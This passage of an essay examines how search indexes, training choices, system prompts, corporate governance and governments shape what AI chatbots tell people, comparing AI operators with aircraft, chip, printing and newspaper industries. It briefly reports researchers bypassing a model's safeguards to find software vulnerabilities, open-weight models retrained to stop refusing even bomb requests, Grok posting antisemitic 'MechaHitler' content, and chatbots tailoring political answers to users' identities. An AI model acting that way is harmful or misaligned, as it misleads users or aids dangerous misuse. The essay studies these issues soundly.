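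Grounding requires a search index, a large and constantly updated catalogue of web pages. The antitrust scholar Maurice Stucke argues in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *AI, Antitrust, and the Future of the Marketplace of Ideas* that Google's index is a bottleneck for the whole industry. Google has a reason to give its own model, Gemini, better search results than it gives competitors, or to charge competitors heavily for access. Google refused OpenAI's request for a partnership on grounding.

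Google's advantage comes largely from its users. Each time somebody searches and picks a result, Google learns a little about which pages answer which questions. The federal court that found Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly noted that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined. Microsoft, which owns Bing, would need 17.5 years to gather the query and click data that Google gathers in 13 months. According to Stucke, this extra data matters most for rare questions and recent events.

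The cost of training explains none of this. Even if training a frontier model were free, a new chatbot company would still need someone else's search index to answer questions about today's news, and so would a public library running an open-weight model on its own computer. Neither could get a record of what billions of people clicked on by buying chips.

Stucke's own test of the bottleneck is less convincing. In October 2025 he asked three chatbots about the assassination of the political commentator Charlie Kirk the month before. Gemini described it correctly, while ChatGPT and Claude responded as if Kirk were alive. He attributes the errors to their lack of access to Google's index. But every major news outlet had covered the killing, so a search on Bing or the smaller search engine Brave would almost certainly have returned the news too. More likely, the two chatbots answered from their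 training data without searching.

A year later, the seven products in the election test had produced 1.57 million citations, or about ten per answer, so companies without Google's index evidently have some way to ground their answers. It is harder to say whether they do it as well. Even Microsoft's Copilot got a quarter of voting questions wrong. Such errors could come from a poor index or from a model that picks the wrong page from a good one.

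Stucke argues that a search company can affect what a competitor's model tells people by changing how it ranks results, without any access to the model. Models that search tend to read only the first page of results. If the search company moves a newspaper to the third page, the newspaper also disappears from the answers of every chatbot that depends on that search engine.

### Which sites the models cite

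Even with one dominant index, models could draw on many publishers or only a few. In Pew's data from March 2025, the three sites cited most in Google's summaries, Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit, together accounted for 15% of the links. Concentration would be highest if each of these sites and every other cited site had 5%. That would give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 500, far below the threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market. The same three sites made up 17% of the links in ordinary results, so the summaries were, if anything, slightly less dependent on them.

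News sites were only 5% of the links in both cases, but in the election test local and regional outlets supplied 17% of citations, national outlets 10.8%, and campaign websites 4.6%. When researchers asked about attacks on a candidate, local news rose to 31% of citations, and reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% to 4%. These counts group sites by type, so they can't show whether a few newspaper chains provided most of the local news.

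Citing many sites doesn't spread control very widely if one company's software chooses among them, because an outlet can supply a fact without having any say in which other facts appear next to it.

Different models seem to choose different sources. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced what five models searched for, found and cited when asked about the 2026 Senate races. Grok drew heavily on the New York Times, while Claude relied on Wikipedia. Grok's use of the New York Times is surprising because its owner, Elon Musk, has often attacked the newspaper, and it suggests that a model's choice of sources doesn't automatically follow its owner's opinions.

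## Who can change a model's answers

An operator's control over a model's answers depends on whether it can change them, how precisely it can change them, whether users would notice, and whether users could leave if they did. An operator that can make only crude changes may make its chatbot's answers stranger without spreading the view it intended.

### An operator's means

An operator that trains its own model can choose the pre-training data. In The Argument, Demsas names Google Patents, Wikipedia, the document site Scribd, the New York Times and the PLOS scientific journals as the largest sources of training data for Google's T5 and Meta's Llama. The choice of text seems to affect some answers. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), changing the language of a question shifted most models' positions more than any other change to the prompt did.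 One likely reason is that Turkish documents tend to support Turkey's position on the disputed Aegean islands, while Greek documents tend to support Greece's.

Broad values seem to vary less. Demsas's colleague Kelsey Piper asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek the same 15 questions in several languages and found that the answers stayed liberal and secular. A developer that dislikes this result can filter or add to its training data, but then it has to train a new base model, which takes months and can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

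Training after that stage is much cheaper. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, describes how it works. Developers first show the model examples of prompts paired with good answers, and as few as 1,000 pairs can teach it to follow instructions. Then the model writes between four and nine answers to each of many further prompts, and human annotators rank them. The developer uses the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. In the standard version, the scores satisfy

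probability that annotators prefer answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If one answer scores two points higher than another, annotators would prefer it about 88% of the time. Finally, the developer adjusts the original model so that its answers score highly. This trains the model to match the annotators' preferences, and somebody has to tell the annotators which political questions have a right answer and whose views deserve consideration. OpenAI publishes its rules as a Model Spec and Anthropic publishes a constitution, but developers disclose only part of the process.

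Standing instructions, usually called the system prompt, require no training. The operator's software adds them to every conversation before the user's first message. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told PolitiFact that a single sentence can fundamentally change how these systems respond. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study, partly supports this. Instructions to adopt a right-wing, authoritarian persona moved every model in the intended direction, but instructions to adopt a left-wing, libertarian persona had mixed effects on the smaller models' economic answers.

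An operator can also intervene inside the model while it runs. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that changing the output of selected attention heads, the components that combine information from different words, shifted models' political answers in several languages without full retraining.

When a chatbot searches before it answers, the operator chooses where it looks. An operator can also write the source. xAI, now SpaceXAI, used its model to write an encyclopedia called Grokipedia. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites a January 2026 Guardian report that ChatGPT was using Grokipedia as a source. SpaceXAI can therefore affect some of a competitor's answers by editing Grokipedia.

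Lastly, an operator can refuse to answer a question or to serve a customer. Timoneda cites a finding that Google's chatbot refused to answer 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian but only 19% of those asked in English. Stanley worries more about operators refusing customers. He compares AI companies to credit card companies, which have blocked payments to sexually oriented businesses and to journalists out of favour with government officials.

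| Means | What a change requires once a model exists | Rough time to take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | A new base model | Months |
| Later training | From a few hundred examples to tens of thousands | Hours to weeks |
| Standing instructions | A few sentences | Minutes |
| Search sources | New search settings or instructions | Minutes |
| Refusal | A filter, an instruction or a closed account | Minutes |

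A company that pays to train a model can then change the model's answers every day for almost nothing. A company that runs somebody else's open-weight model has most of the same discretion without having paid for the training.

### Grok in 2025

Grok is the best-documented case of an owner trying to change a chatbot's politics, because it answers in public on Musk's X and Musk often announces the changes himself. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, an xAI employee acting alone added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa to Grok's system prompt in May 2025. Grok repeated the idea in public until xAI disabled the instruction.

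Musk initiated the next changes. In June, Grok told a user that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier than left-wing violence, which several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Over the first weekend of July, xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated" (Michigan Public, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). xAI also instructed it to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, 2025). In May, Grok had declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the July instructions, it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

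By Tuesday, 8 July, Grok was praising Adolf Hitler, calling itself "MechaHitler" and posting antisemitic remarks. xAI removed the instruction about political incorrectness that day and apologised later in the week. It blamed a software update that had accidentally restored some old instructions and stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Musk also said that Grok had been too compliant with what users asked. Both explanations attribute the behaviour mainly to the text and software around the model, not to retraining.

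xAI kept editing. On 8 July, Grok's answer to a question about the number of genders was "potentially infinite". On 11 July, with instructions not to trust the mainstream media blindly, the answer was two. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, one of his own favourite concerns, as WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) recounts. On 15 July, a week after removing the instruction about politically incorrect claims, xAI brought it back.

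An owner's opinions can apparently also reach users without anyone ordering it. When someone asked Grok 4, released that month, what it thought, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said. xAI said it had not intended this, and explained that the model's reasoning was that an AI has no opinions but that xAI had built it. Willison (2025) quotes this explanation, along with a new instruction that answers must come from independent analysis. In an AFP test carried by SpaceDaily, Grok checked Musk's posts before taking a side between Israel and Palestine, but most of its answers didn't mention him.

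### Two readings of the case

The New York Times measured the effect of xAI's changes to Grok's system prompt by asking Grok 41 political questions from a University of Chicago survey under different prompts xAI had used. By 11 July, answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination (quoted in FlowingData, 2025).

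In Demsas's reading, the training data made it hard for the model's owner to change its answers. Musk made a similar complaint on 12 July, writing that he had spent several hours on the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", Maginative reported. He expected the next foundation model to be much better.

But the same results show that one company changed a large share of its chatbot's political answers within days by editing a few sentences in its instructions. The New York Times also tested a version of Grok that xAI sold to businesses without these instructions, and its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. Such changes can affect many people even when the chatbot is a minor one. According to Momentic, Grok's website had about 200 million visits in October 2026, or nearly 7 million a day, compared with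 about 195 million a day for ChatGPT's. The Grok figure doesn't include its replies on X.

Both readings fit the evidence from July 2025 because they depend on different standards for success. Musk could easily make Grok sound more conservative on many questions, but he couldn't get the answers he wanted on all of them, and the attempt embarrassed the company. A few hours of editing instructions is also a weak test of what an owner can do. If training data were a lasting obstacle, Grok's political answers should have drifted back towards those of other models as xAI released new versions.

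Early measurements suggested that this might be happening. Demsas cites an analysis in which Grok 4 leaned left, slightly more than Claude did. Three studies from autumn 2026 had less reassuring results.

Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems. The scripted users were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity, which they revealed over seven messages. In the conversations about abortion, the user then asked whether it should be legal and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI judges scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases) and agreed on 94% of their classifications. Grok 4.3 declined to take a position 85% of the time. When it did take one, its average score was close to 0 with strongly conservative users and about 4 with strongly liberal ones. The older Grok 3 had also adapted its answers to liberal users. A single bias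 score would not have shown this change, because Grok's average position was about the same in both versions.

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested the same version of Grok in Swedish before Sweden's September election. They collected 148,302 responses by asking six models to write essays, posts and other texts about 107 policy proposals. Grok differed most from the others on migration, crime and gender. Yet Grok's positions were closest to those of the centre-left Social Democrats, as were every other model's. The differences in distance between parties were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so this doesn't show that Grok favoured the Social Democrats. But an owner with Musk's politics and precise control over Grok would be unlikely to choose this result.

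Grokipedia gives a longer sample of the model's writing. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared its biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's. For nine in ten Republicans but only about half the Democrats, Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it. The politicians' own ideology explained the difference, as Grokipedia's biographies of the most liberal politicians read as further left than Wikipedia's and those of the most conservative as further right. Biographies of Republicans whose races had attracted money from Musk's political committee had no extra slant.

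By late 2026, training data had not brought Grok back to the same answers as its competitors on the topics Musk cares about most. But the differences were uneven, and outsiders can't tell how many were deliberate.

### How precise a change can be

Precision matters because people notice a clumsy change, as they did with Grok. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) found that changing a model's politics is cheap but hard to confine to one subject. They wrote 200 economics questions and had another model draft right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers in dry academic prose. The answers were factually defensible, mentioned no parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's automatic screening for training data. They then gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a little further training on each set.

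Training on the right-leaning answers moved the model to the right on criminal justice, the environment and other subjects that the data never mentioned, and training on the left-leaning answers moved it to the left. Its score on a standard mathematics test changed by no more than one percentage point, so a customer who checked only whether the model still worked would have found nothing wrong.

The side effects were harder to hide. Graham and colleagues also asked 85 leading questions to draw out hard-right views and 85 to draw out hard-left ones, and scored how extreme the answers were from 0 to 1.

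| Model | Hard-right questions | Hard-left questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 before the extra training | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| After right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| After left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

Training on right-leaning economics made the model more extreme on both the hard-right and hard-left questions, and slightly more so on the hard-left set. Training on a taste for country music had an even larger effect, raising the hard-right score to 0.65. Somebody who wanted only to make a model favour lower taxes could end up with one that gives alarming answers about race or political violence.

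An operator with a large staff could probably make more precise changes by using far more than 200 examples, testing thousands of questions, and correcting unwanted changes before anyone saw them. Graham and colleagues tried only a simple remedy, mixing in generic training data, and the shift persisted. Their experiment shows that it takes little to shift a model's politics, but it doesn't show how precisely a determined operator could do so.

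Chatbots already behave differently depending on the subject and the user. In Timoneda's conversations about abortion, Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3% of its answers to everyone else. Google's open-weight Gemma took no position in 900 answers. GPT-5.5 nearly always took one, and its average score ranged from 8.4 for strongly liberal users to 4.8 for strongly conservative ones. All six systems readily adapted to users' opinions about pineapple on pizza, so Timoneda argues that their restraint on politics results from policy rather than inability.

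A model can therefore have a detailed set of political habits, and its developer may not have chosen all of them. Anthropic states that it wants Claude to be even-handed, and it had no obvious reason to want Claude to answer one group of users ten times as often as the rest. A model's tendency to agree with users also works against an owner who wants to spread a particular view. If GPT-5.5 gives liberals and conservatives different answers about abortion, users partly control what it says.

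### Whether anyone would notice

Users noticed Grok's worst answers at once because they were outrageous and appeared on X. Most people talk to a chatbot in private and have nothing to compare its answers with, so none of them alone could see a small change in how often the model favours one side.

An auditor can do better by asking the same question many times, but smaller changes take far more answers to detect. Suppose half of a model's answers favour one side of an issue and an operator raises this to 90%. About 20 answers from before the change and 20 from after would give an auditor an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. If the operator raises the share only to 55%, the auditor needs about 1,560 answers from each period. Timoneda's experiment had 50 conversations for each combination of system, topic and identity, which is enough to detect large differences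 but not a five-point one.

To detect a change, the auditor must also have been testing the affected subject and type of user before it happened. Finding a change doesn't show who caused it. Timoneda notes that an outsider usually can't tell whether a behaviour comes from training, the system prompt or a filter. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after the "white genocide" edit. This makes changes to the prompts easier to spot, but doesn't show what the company does in training.

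Employees are probably the people most likely to notice a hidden change, since some of them have to write the instructions or prepare the data. But a single employee can also make a change that the company didn't approve, as happened with Grok in May 2025.

### Who controls the operator

Anthropic's filing of October 2026 gives an unusually full account of who can overrule a frontier developer's management. It provides for five classes of stock, only one of which, Class A, is for sale to the public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains how the votes are divided:

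| Holder | Stock | Power |
|---|---|---|
| The seven co-founders | One Class F share | 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | One Class T share | Elects a majority of the board |
| Public shareholders | Class A | At most 49.9% of the vote between them |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Class N | No vote, except where the law requires one |

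Because 50.1% is always a majority, public shareholders can't outvote the founders even by voting unanimously. The founders hold the Class F share through a company of their own, and a majority of them must agree on how to vote it, so four people can decide almost any shareholder vote. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once that company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

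The trust is the main check on the founders. It has five seats, one of which was vacant in October, and its members include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trustees elect their own successors and that the agreement governing the trust isn't public. Outsiders therefore don't know the conditions under which shareholders could dissolve it. The trust's share has no expiry date. After the founders' share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that this slows a takeover.

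These rules protect Anthropic from investors who might want a more profitable or more partisan Claude, and from suppliers such as Amazon and Google, which can pressure the company through contracts but not through votes. They also leave very few people who could stop the founders if they wanted to slant Claude's answers. The trust could replace most of the board, but it would first have to learn that the answers were being slanted.

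Executives and staff decide what goes into the training data and the system prompt, and nobody votes on individual answers. The voting rules matter mainly after a dispute has begun, when somebody must decide whether a policy continues and who loses their job over it.

### Governments

A government can change what chatbots tell people by pressuring their operators, and this is easier when there are few operators. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude received 93% of visits to the seven leading assistants in October 2026, and all three belong to American companies. An American administration that wanted to influence most conversations with these assistants would need to pressure only three companies.

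The United States has so far expressed its political preferences about AI models mainly as a customer. The 2025 executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" warned that ideological bias in a model can distort the quality and accuracy of its output. As its title indicates, the order concerns the government's own use of AI. It was one of several orders that accompanied the administration's AI Action Plan, according to the law firm DWT (2025). Under such an order, an agency can refuse to buy a model, but a company that sells the same model to the public may not want to maintain a separate version for the government.

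Companies may also adjust their models before anyone orders them to. *How LLM Alignment Can Help Counteract Big Tech's Centralization of Power* (Peter, 2025) notes that Meta had announced that its models would accommodate American conservatism more and match Grok's political leaning more closely. Commentators took this as an attempt by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to please the administration.

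In June 2026 the government used a much stronger power, export controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for selected cybersecurity partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

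Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days later. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases, and had promised the government earlier access to future models. Anthropic also reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. A senior official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) blamed the controls on the company's response to the government's concerns. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because the government had applied no formal test or agreed threshold.

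The action concerned hacking, and there is no evidence that officials asked for any change to Claude's political answers. But it showed that one letter could make a frontier model unavailable worldwide. Other companies evidently learned from this. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request and launched it widely only after officials had agreed, as the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes.

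Adam Conner fears that an administration could secretly demand changes to a model's content as a condition of release. This is speculation, but secrecy makes it hard to rule out. The administration finished a "voluntary framework" for frontier models in August and declined to publish it. Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October 2026) that the public still didn't know which models the framework covered. The James Madison Institute, on the other side of politics, makes the related argument that a regulatory choke point created with good intentions will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it.

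Operators have some defences. According to Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a federal court ruled in August that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic by designating it a supply-chain risk. Competition also offers some protection. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, argues that the June restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. The same reasoning would apply to political content, since a government gains little by changing one company's answers if users can easily get the old ones from another.

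China regulates content directly. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity. These rules bind every provider of such services in the country, so having many Chinese developers doesn't lead to a variety of answers on the forbidden subjects.

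Some of this restriction can reach users abroad. Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, and DeepSeek's reportedly follow Chinese censorship guidelines, according to Peter. A filter on DeepSeek's website doesn't affect people who download the weights, but any refusals the company trained into the model do. Tests of general politics may not detect such refusals. In Timoneda's experiment, DeepSeek readily discussed independence for Catalonia, where Beijing presumably has less at stake than in Taiwan or Tibet.

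### What an open-weight model lets users undo

People who dislike one chatbot's answers can usually open another in a few seconds. Switching is harder for a business that has built its software around one model, or for someone reading the AI summary above a search result. Switching helps only if the other models answer differently. If a government or a shared training practice has affected all the leading operators, the remaining alternative is an open-weight model, which is only a few months behind the best closed models on public tests.

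Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can write new standing instructions, remove the filters and choose the search sources. Nobody else can change that copy overnight or withdraw it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. An order like the one in June could stop Anthropic's service, but it couldn't delete copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

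The user can also reverse some of the later training. Methods such as low-rank adaptation make this affordable. A model consists largely of big grids of numbers, and full retraining can change every number in a grid W. Low-rank adaptation leaves W alone and learns a correction made from two much thinner grids, B and A:

new grid = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B and A are 16 numbers wide, the correction needs only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. Soon after DeepSeek released its model, Perplexity, the American AI search company, released a version retrained to remove the Chinese censorship. Peter suggests that a coalition of doctors could likewise adapt a model to give reliable information about vaccines, or a government could provide one for questions about voting.

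The same technique can add a bias as easily as it removes one. Graham and colleagues used it to reproduce the political shifts they studied in Gemma 3, an open-weight model. Online communities have used similar retraining to stop models from refusing requests, including requests for instructions on how to build a bomb.

Pre-training is much harder to undo. A small correction can make a model willing to discuss a subject, but it can't supply facts that the developer left out of the data. A search tool can supply some of them. Users also have to know what needs correcting. A refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square is obvious, but a slight preference for one side in a trade dispute could survive the retraining because nobody looked for it. Peter adds that retraining may get harder as companies get better at controlling their models.

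Most people will never retrain a model or own the hardware to run a large one. They will use a version hosted by another company, which can edit the model's instructions, choose its sources and refuse requests. Someone who moved from DeepSeek's website to Perplexity's version escaped the Chinese rules but still had to trust Perplexity.

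## Comparison with aircraft, chip factories, newspapers and television

An operator can change a chatbot's answers by editing a few sentences, so this power can't come from the size of the operator's investment alone. Aircraft show this even more clearly. Airbus delivered 793 jets in 2025 and Boeing 600, according to AIAA's *Boeing Delivers 600 Jets in 2025, Marking Strongest Year Since 2018* (2026), and a new design would cost either company far more than any published estimate for training an AI model. Yet few people worry that aircraft makers will influence what passengers believe. Car and computer chip makers also need huge investments and have no obvious power over ideas.

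Four questions help to explain when an expensive product gives its maker control over information:

1. How many sellers does the cost leave?
2. Does the product carry claims about the world?
3. Can the seller change it for everyone after the sale?
4. Can buyers check it, or switch to another?

High cost mainly affects the number of sellers. The other answers in this comparison depend on what the product does and whether the seller keeps running it after the customer pays.

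### Jets and chips

Estimates of the cost of developing a new airliner range from about $15 billion to $50 billion. Boeing's outgoing chief executive, Dave Calhoun, gave the higher figure in 2024. Aboulafia (2024), in *April 2024 Letter*, called it ridiculous and estimated around $15 billion, noting that Boeing's airliner division had spent about $50 billion on all of its own research and development over 25 years. McKinsey's *Does a next-generation airliner make business sense?* estimates up to $25 billion, which would take ten to twelve years to earn back. Developing an airliner can cost more than the company itself is worth. According to *A cycle of misery*, an essay on the airliner business, Boeing was worth $375 million when it began developing the 747 in 1965 and spent more than three times that on the aircraft.

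These costs have left two companies selling large jets. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for their 2025 deliveries, ignoring smaller makers, is about 5,100, compared with about 3,970 for visits to chatbots. Brazil's Embraer makes only smaller regional aircraft, and DW names China's Comac as the new competitor to watch.

Catching up with the leader also takes much longer in aviation. When Airbus began producing the A320 in 1988, Boeing had already delivered about 1,500 of its competing 737s. Fortune (2025) reported that by August 2025 the A320 was still 20 deliveries short of the 737's lifetime total. Total deliveries are harder to match than technical quality, so this isn't a direct comparison with AI developers that match a leader's test scores within months. But an AI developer still has less time to profit from a lead than an aircraft maker does.

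Chip factories are the closer parallel for rising costs. A plant cost about $4 million in the early 1970s and roughly $14 billion by 2015, and a modern one can cost $10 billion to $20 billion or more, according to Quartz (2026). Machines account for 70% to 80% of that. One Dutch company, ASML, has a near-monopoly on the machines that print the finest circuits and charges about $380 million for each of the newest ones.

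As costs rose, many chip makers dropped out. The blogger tmychow, in *The Intelligence Consolidation*, counts 26 companies that made one generation of chips in the early 2000s and only three that made the leading generation in 2020. He expects something similar in AI if spending more on compute keeps producing better models. His forecast assumes that a training run will cost about $19 billion in 2028. If costs instead grow by a factor of 2.0 to 2.4 a year, as in published estimates, the most expensive run would cost between $1.6 billion and $4.3 billion by mid-2028, so rising costs may force AI developers out more slowly than he expects.

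Even in chips, consolidation hasn't ended in a monopoly. Taiwan's TSMC had 69.9% of 2025 sales among companies that make chips to order, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026). That share alone puts the index near 4,900. Yet Intel and Samsung both released newest-generation chips in early 2026, months before TSMC was due to, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026).

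The table applies the four questions to seven goods. The newspaper figures come from *Sentence-sliced Text Chapter 6*, an online edition of part of Yochai Benkler's *The Wealth of Networks*. The number of television networks comes from Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026). The entries for cars and railways are general descriptions because their costs vary too much for one figure to be useful.

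| Good | Cost of entry | Sellers | Claims about the world? | Can the seller change it after sale? | Can buyers check or switch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | $15–25 billion for a new design | Two for large jets | No | Only with the airline's help | Airlines check closely but switch slowly |
| Conventional car | High, but many firms can pay it | Many | No | Hardly | Yes |
| Chip factory | $10–20 billion or more | Three for the most advanced chips | No | Hardly | Customers test chips but switch slowly |
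| Railway | High, mostly for track | Often one per route | No | Yes, the timetable and fares | Easy to check, hard to switch |
| Newspaper | $100,000 in New York in 1850 | Many at first, later often one per city | Yes | Each new issue, but not old copies | All readers get the same copy, but may have no second paper |
| Television (US, 1960s) | High, plus a licence | Three networks | Yes | Each new broadcast | All viewers see the same programme and have two alternatives |
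| Frontier AI model | Hundreds of millions of dollars for a training run, billions to stay at the frontier | About four leaders, with followers months behind | Yes | At any time, unless users run their own copy | Answers are private and vary, but switching is easy |

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that large models are less like steam or electricity than like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which pass on and reorganise what other people know. If they are right, the aircraft and chip industries can show how many AI developers a market will support, but newspapers and television are better guides to how those developers could influence public opinion.

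Unlike newspapers and television, a chatbot writes a new answer for each person, so there is no public edition to inspect. Benkler describes mass media as a few production centres sending identical copies to very large audiences. A critic who suspected a newspaper of slanting its reports could buy the same copy as everybody else and keep it for years.

A company that never touches the content can still have a cruder kind of power over information, because access to what it supplies can be cut off. Britain cut Germany's transoceanic telegraph links at the start of the First World War. According to Benkler, the US Navy feared after the war that British control of radio would leave America open to the same tactic, so it brokered the deal that created the Radio Corporation of America. ASML and TSMC are in a similar position today. They can't change a chatbot's answer about vaccines, but a government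 that controlled their exports could decide who is able to build new chatbots.

### The self-driving car

A conventional car is expensive to develop, but its maker has almost no control over how it is used after the sale. The owner chooses the destination, the road and the speed. According to a remark below Demsas's essay in The Argument, self-driving cars may fit her thesis even better than chatbots do. Hundreds of millions of people now control their own cars, whereas a few companies would control self-driving cars and decide on speeding and routes.

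This is a hard case because passengers get very little information from the car, yet the company gains power over them. It could slow down every car in a city overnight or stop serving a district. Passengers would quickly notice either change. They'd be much less likely to notice a route that passed one shopping street instead of another and added a minute to a 20-minute trip, since traffic often causes longer delays. Somebody would have to compare thousands of trips to find the pattern, much as an auditor compares thousands of chatbot answers.

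Most of this is control over what people do rather than what they believe. But the two overlap when the car displays a route as the fastest, because that is a claim about the world, and a passenger who no longer drives has less and less experience to check it against.

The company's new power comes from operating the product after the sale, not from development costs. If the company could update every car remotely, it would have the same power over passengers even if the driving system had been cheap to build. It would have none if nobody could update the cars, even if they were very expensive. Development costs matter when a passenger dislikes the company's choices and looks for another company, because leaving is harder if only two companies can afford to develop driving software.

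An open-weight model running on someone's own computer is like a conventional car, because the developer can't change it remotely. ChatGPT is more like a self-driving car, since its developer can still change it after release. The two models could cost the same to train and still give their developers very different amounts of control.

### Printing, and the permission to print

Printing is the usual example of a technology that took control of information away from a few people. According to The Argument, Western Europe produced 2.7 million books in the 1300s and 12.5 million printed books between 1454 and 1500. Dittmar and Seabold, writing for the LSE, found that book prices fell by 2.4% a year for more than a century after Gutenberg, which amounts to a fall of about 91% over a hundred years. When they adjusted for changes in the books themselves, such as content and illustrations, the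 rate was 1.7% a year, or about 82% over a hundred years.

Printers nevertheless had large fixed costs and few local competitors. According to Dittmar, only about 200 of more than 1,000 European cities had presses by 1500. Moving books between cities was expensive, so many printers had a local monopoly. When one more printer set up in a city, prices there fell by 25%.

The number of printers also affected which ideas spread. Dittmar and Seabold classified the long, descriptive titles of religious books by whether their language was more Protestant or more Catholic. Protestant ideas spread further in cities where several printers had been competing just before Luther circulated his theses in 1517. The effect remained when they used chance events that had changed the number of local printers, which helps separate the effect of competition from that of a city's wealth or openness to new religion.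 This is some of the best evidence that having few producers can narrow what people read, but it concerns how fast new ideas spread and doesn't show that any single printer steered a city's opinions.

England had the same technology but far tighter limits on who could use it. In 1557 Queen Mary gave a London guild, the Stationers' Company, the exclusive right to print for sale. In 1577 London had close to 200 printers, but royal grants had reserved the most profitable books for a few senior members of the guild, according to Primary Sources on Copyright. In 1637 a royal court, the Star Chamber, issued a decree that allowed only 20 master printers in England, apart from the royal and university printers. Most could have no more than two presses, and each had to put up a £300 bond as a promise to print only licensed books. Rushworth's *The Star Chamber on printing, 1637* preserves the text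 of the decree.

The decree also barred carpenters from making a press, and smiths from forging its iron parts, without telling the guild who it was for. The court probably would not have needed this rule if the price of a press had kept people out of the trade.

According to Barker, England had no provincial newspapers before Parliament let the licensing law lapse in 1695, but had over 20 by the early 1720s and over 40 by the middle of the century. Presses hadn't suddenly become cheap, so the law must have been the main obstacle. Governments then tried other ways to control the press, which Benkler lists as libel prosecutions, high stamp taxes and bribery.

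Peter uses England's near-monopoly on printing as a precedent for AI, arguing that authorities and companies have fought over each new medium in turn. The precedent is weaker than it looks in one respect, because even this official near-monopoly gave rather patchy control over what people read. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557*, warns against assuming that the Stationers' guild censored whatever its members printed. From 1557 to 1571, only about 50 of the roughly 1,600 entries in its register recorded an official licence. The Crown relied more on statutes and proclamations against particular books.

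### When newspapers became expensive

In 1835, James Gordon Bennett founded the New York *Herald* with $500, or about $10,400 in 2005 dollars. By 1840, according to Benkler, starting a similar paper cost between $5,000 and $10,000. By 1850 it cost $100,000, or about $2.4 million in 2005 dollars.

That is a 200-fold increase in 15 years, or about 42% a year before adjusting for inflation. The estimated cost of training frontier models has grown much faster, at rates that would raise it 200-fold in six to eight years.

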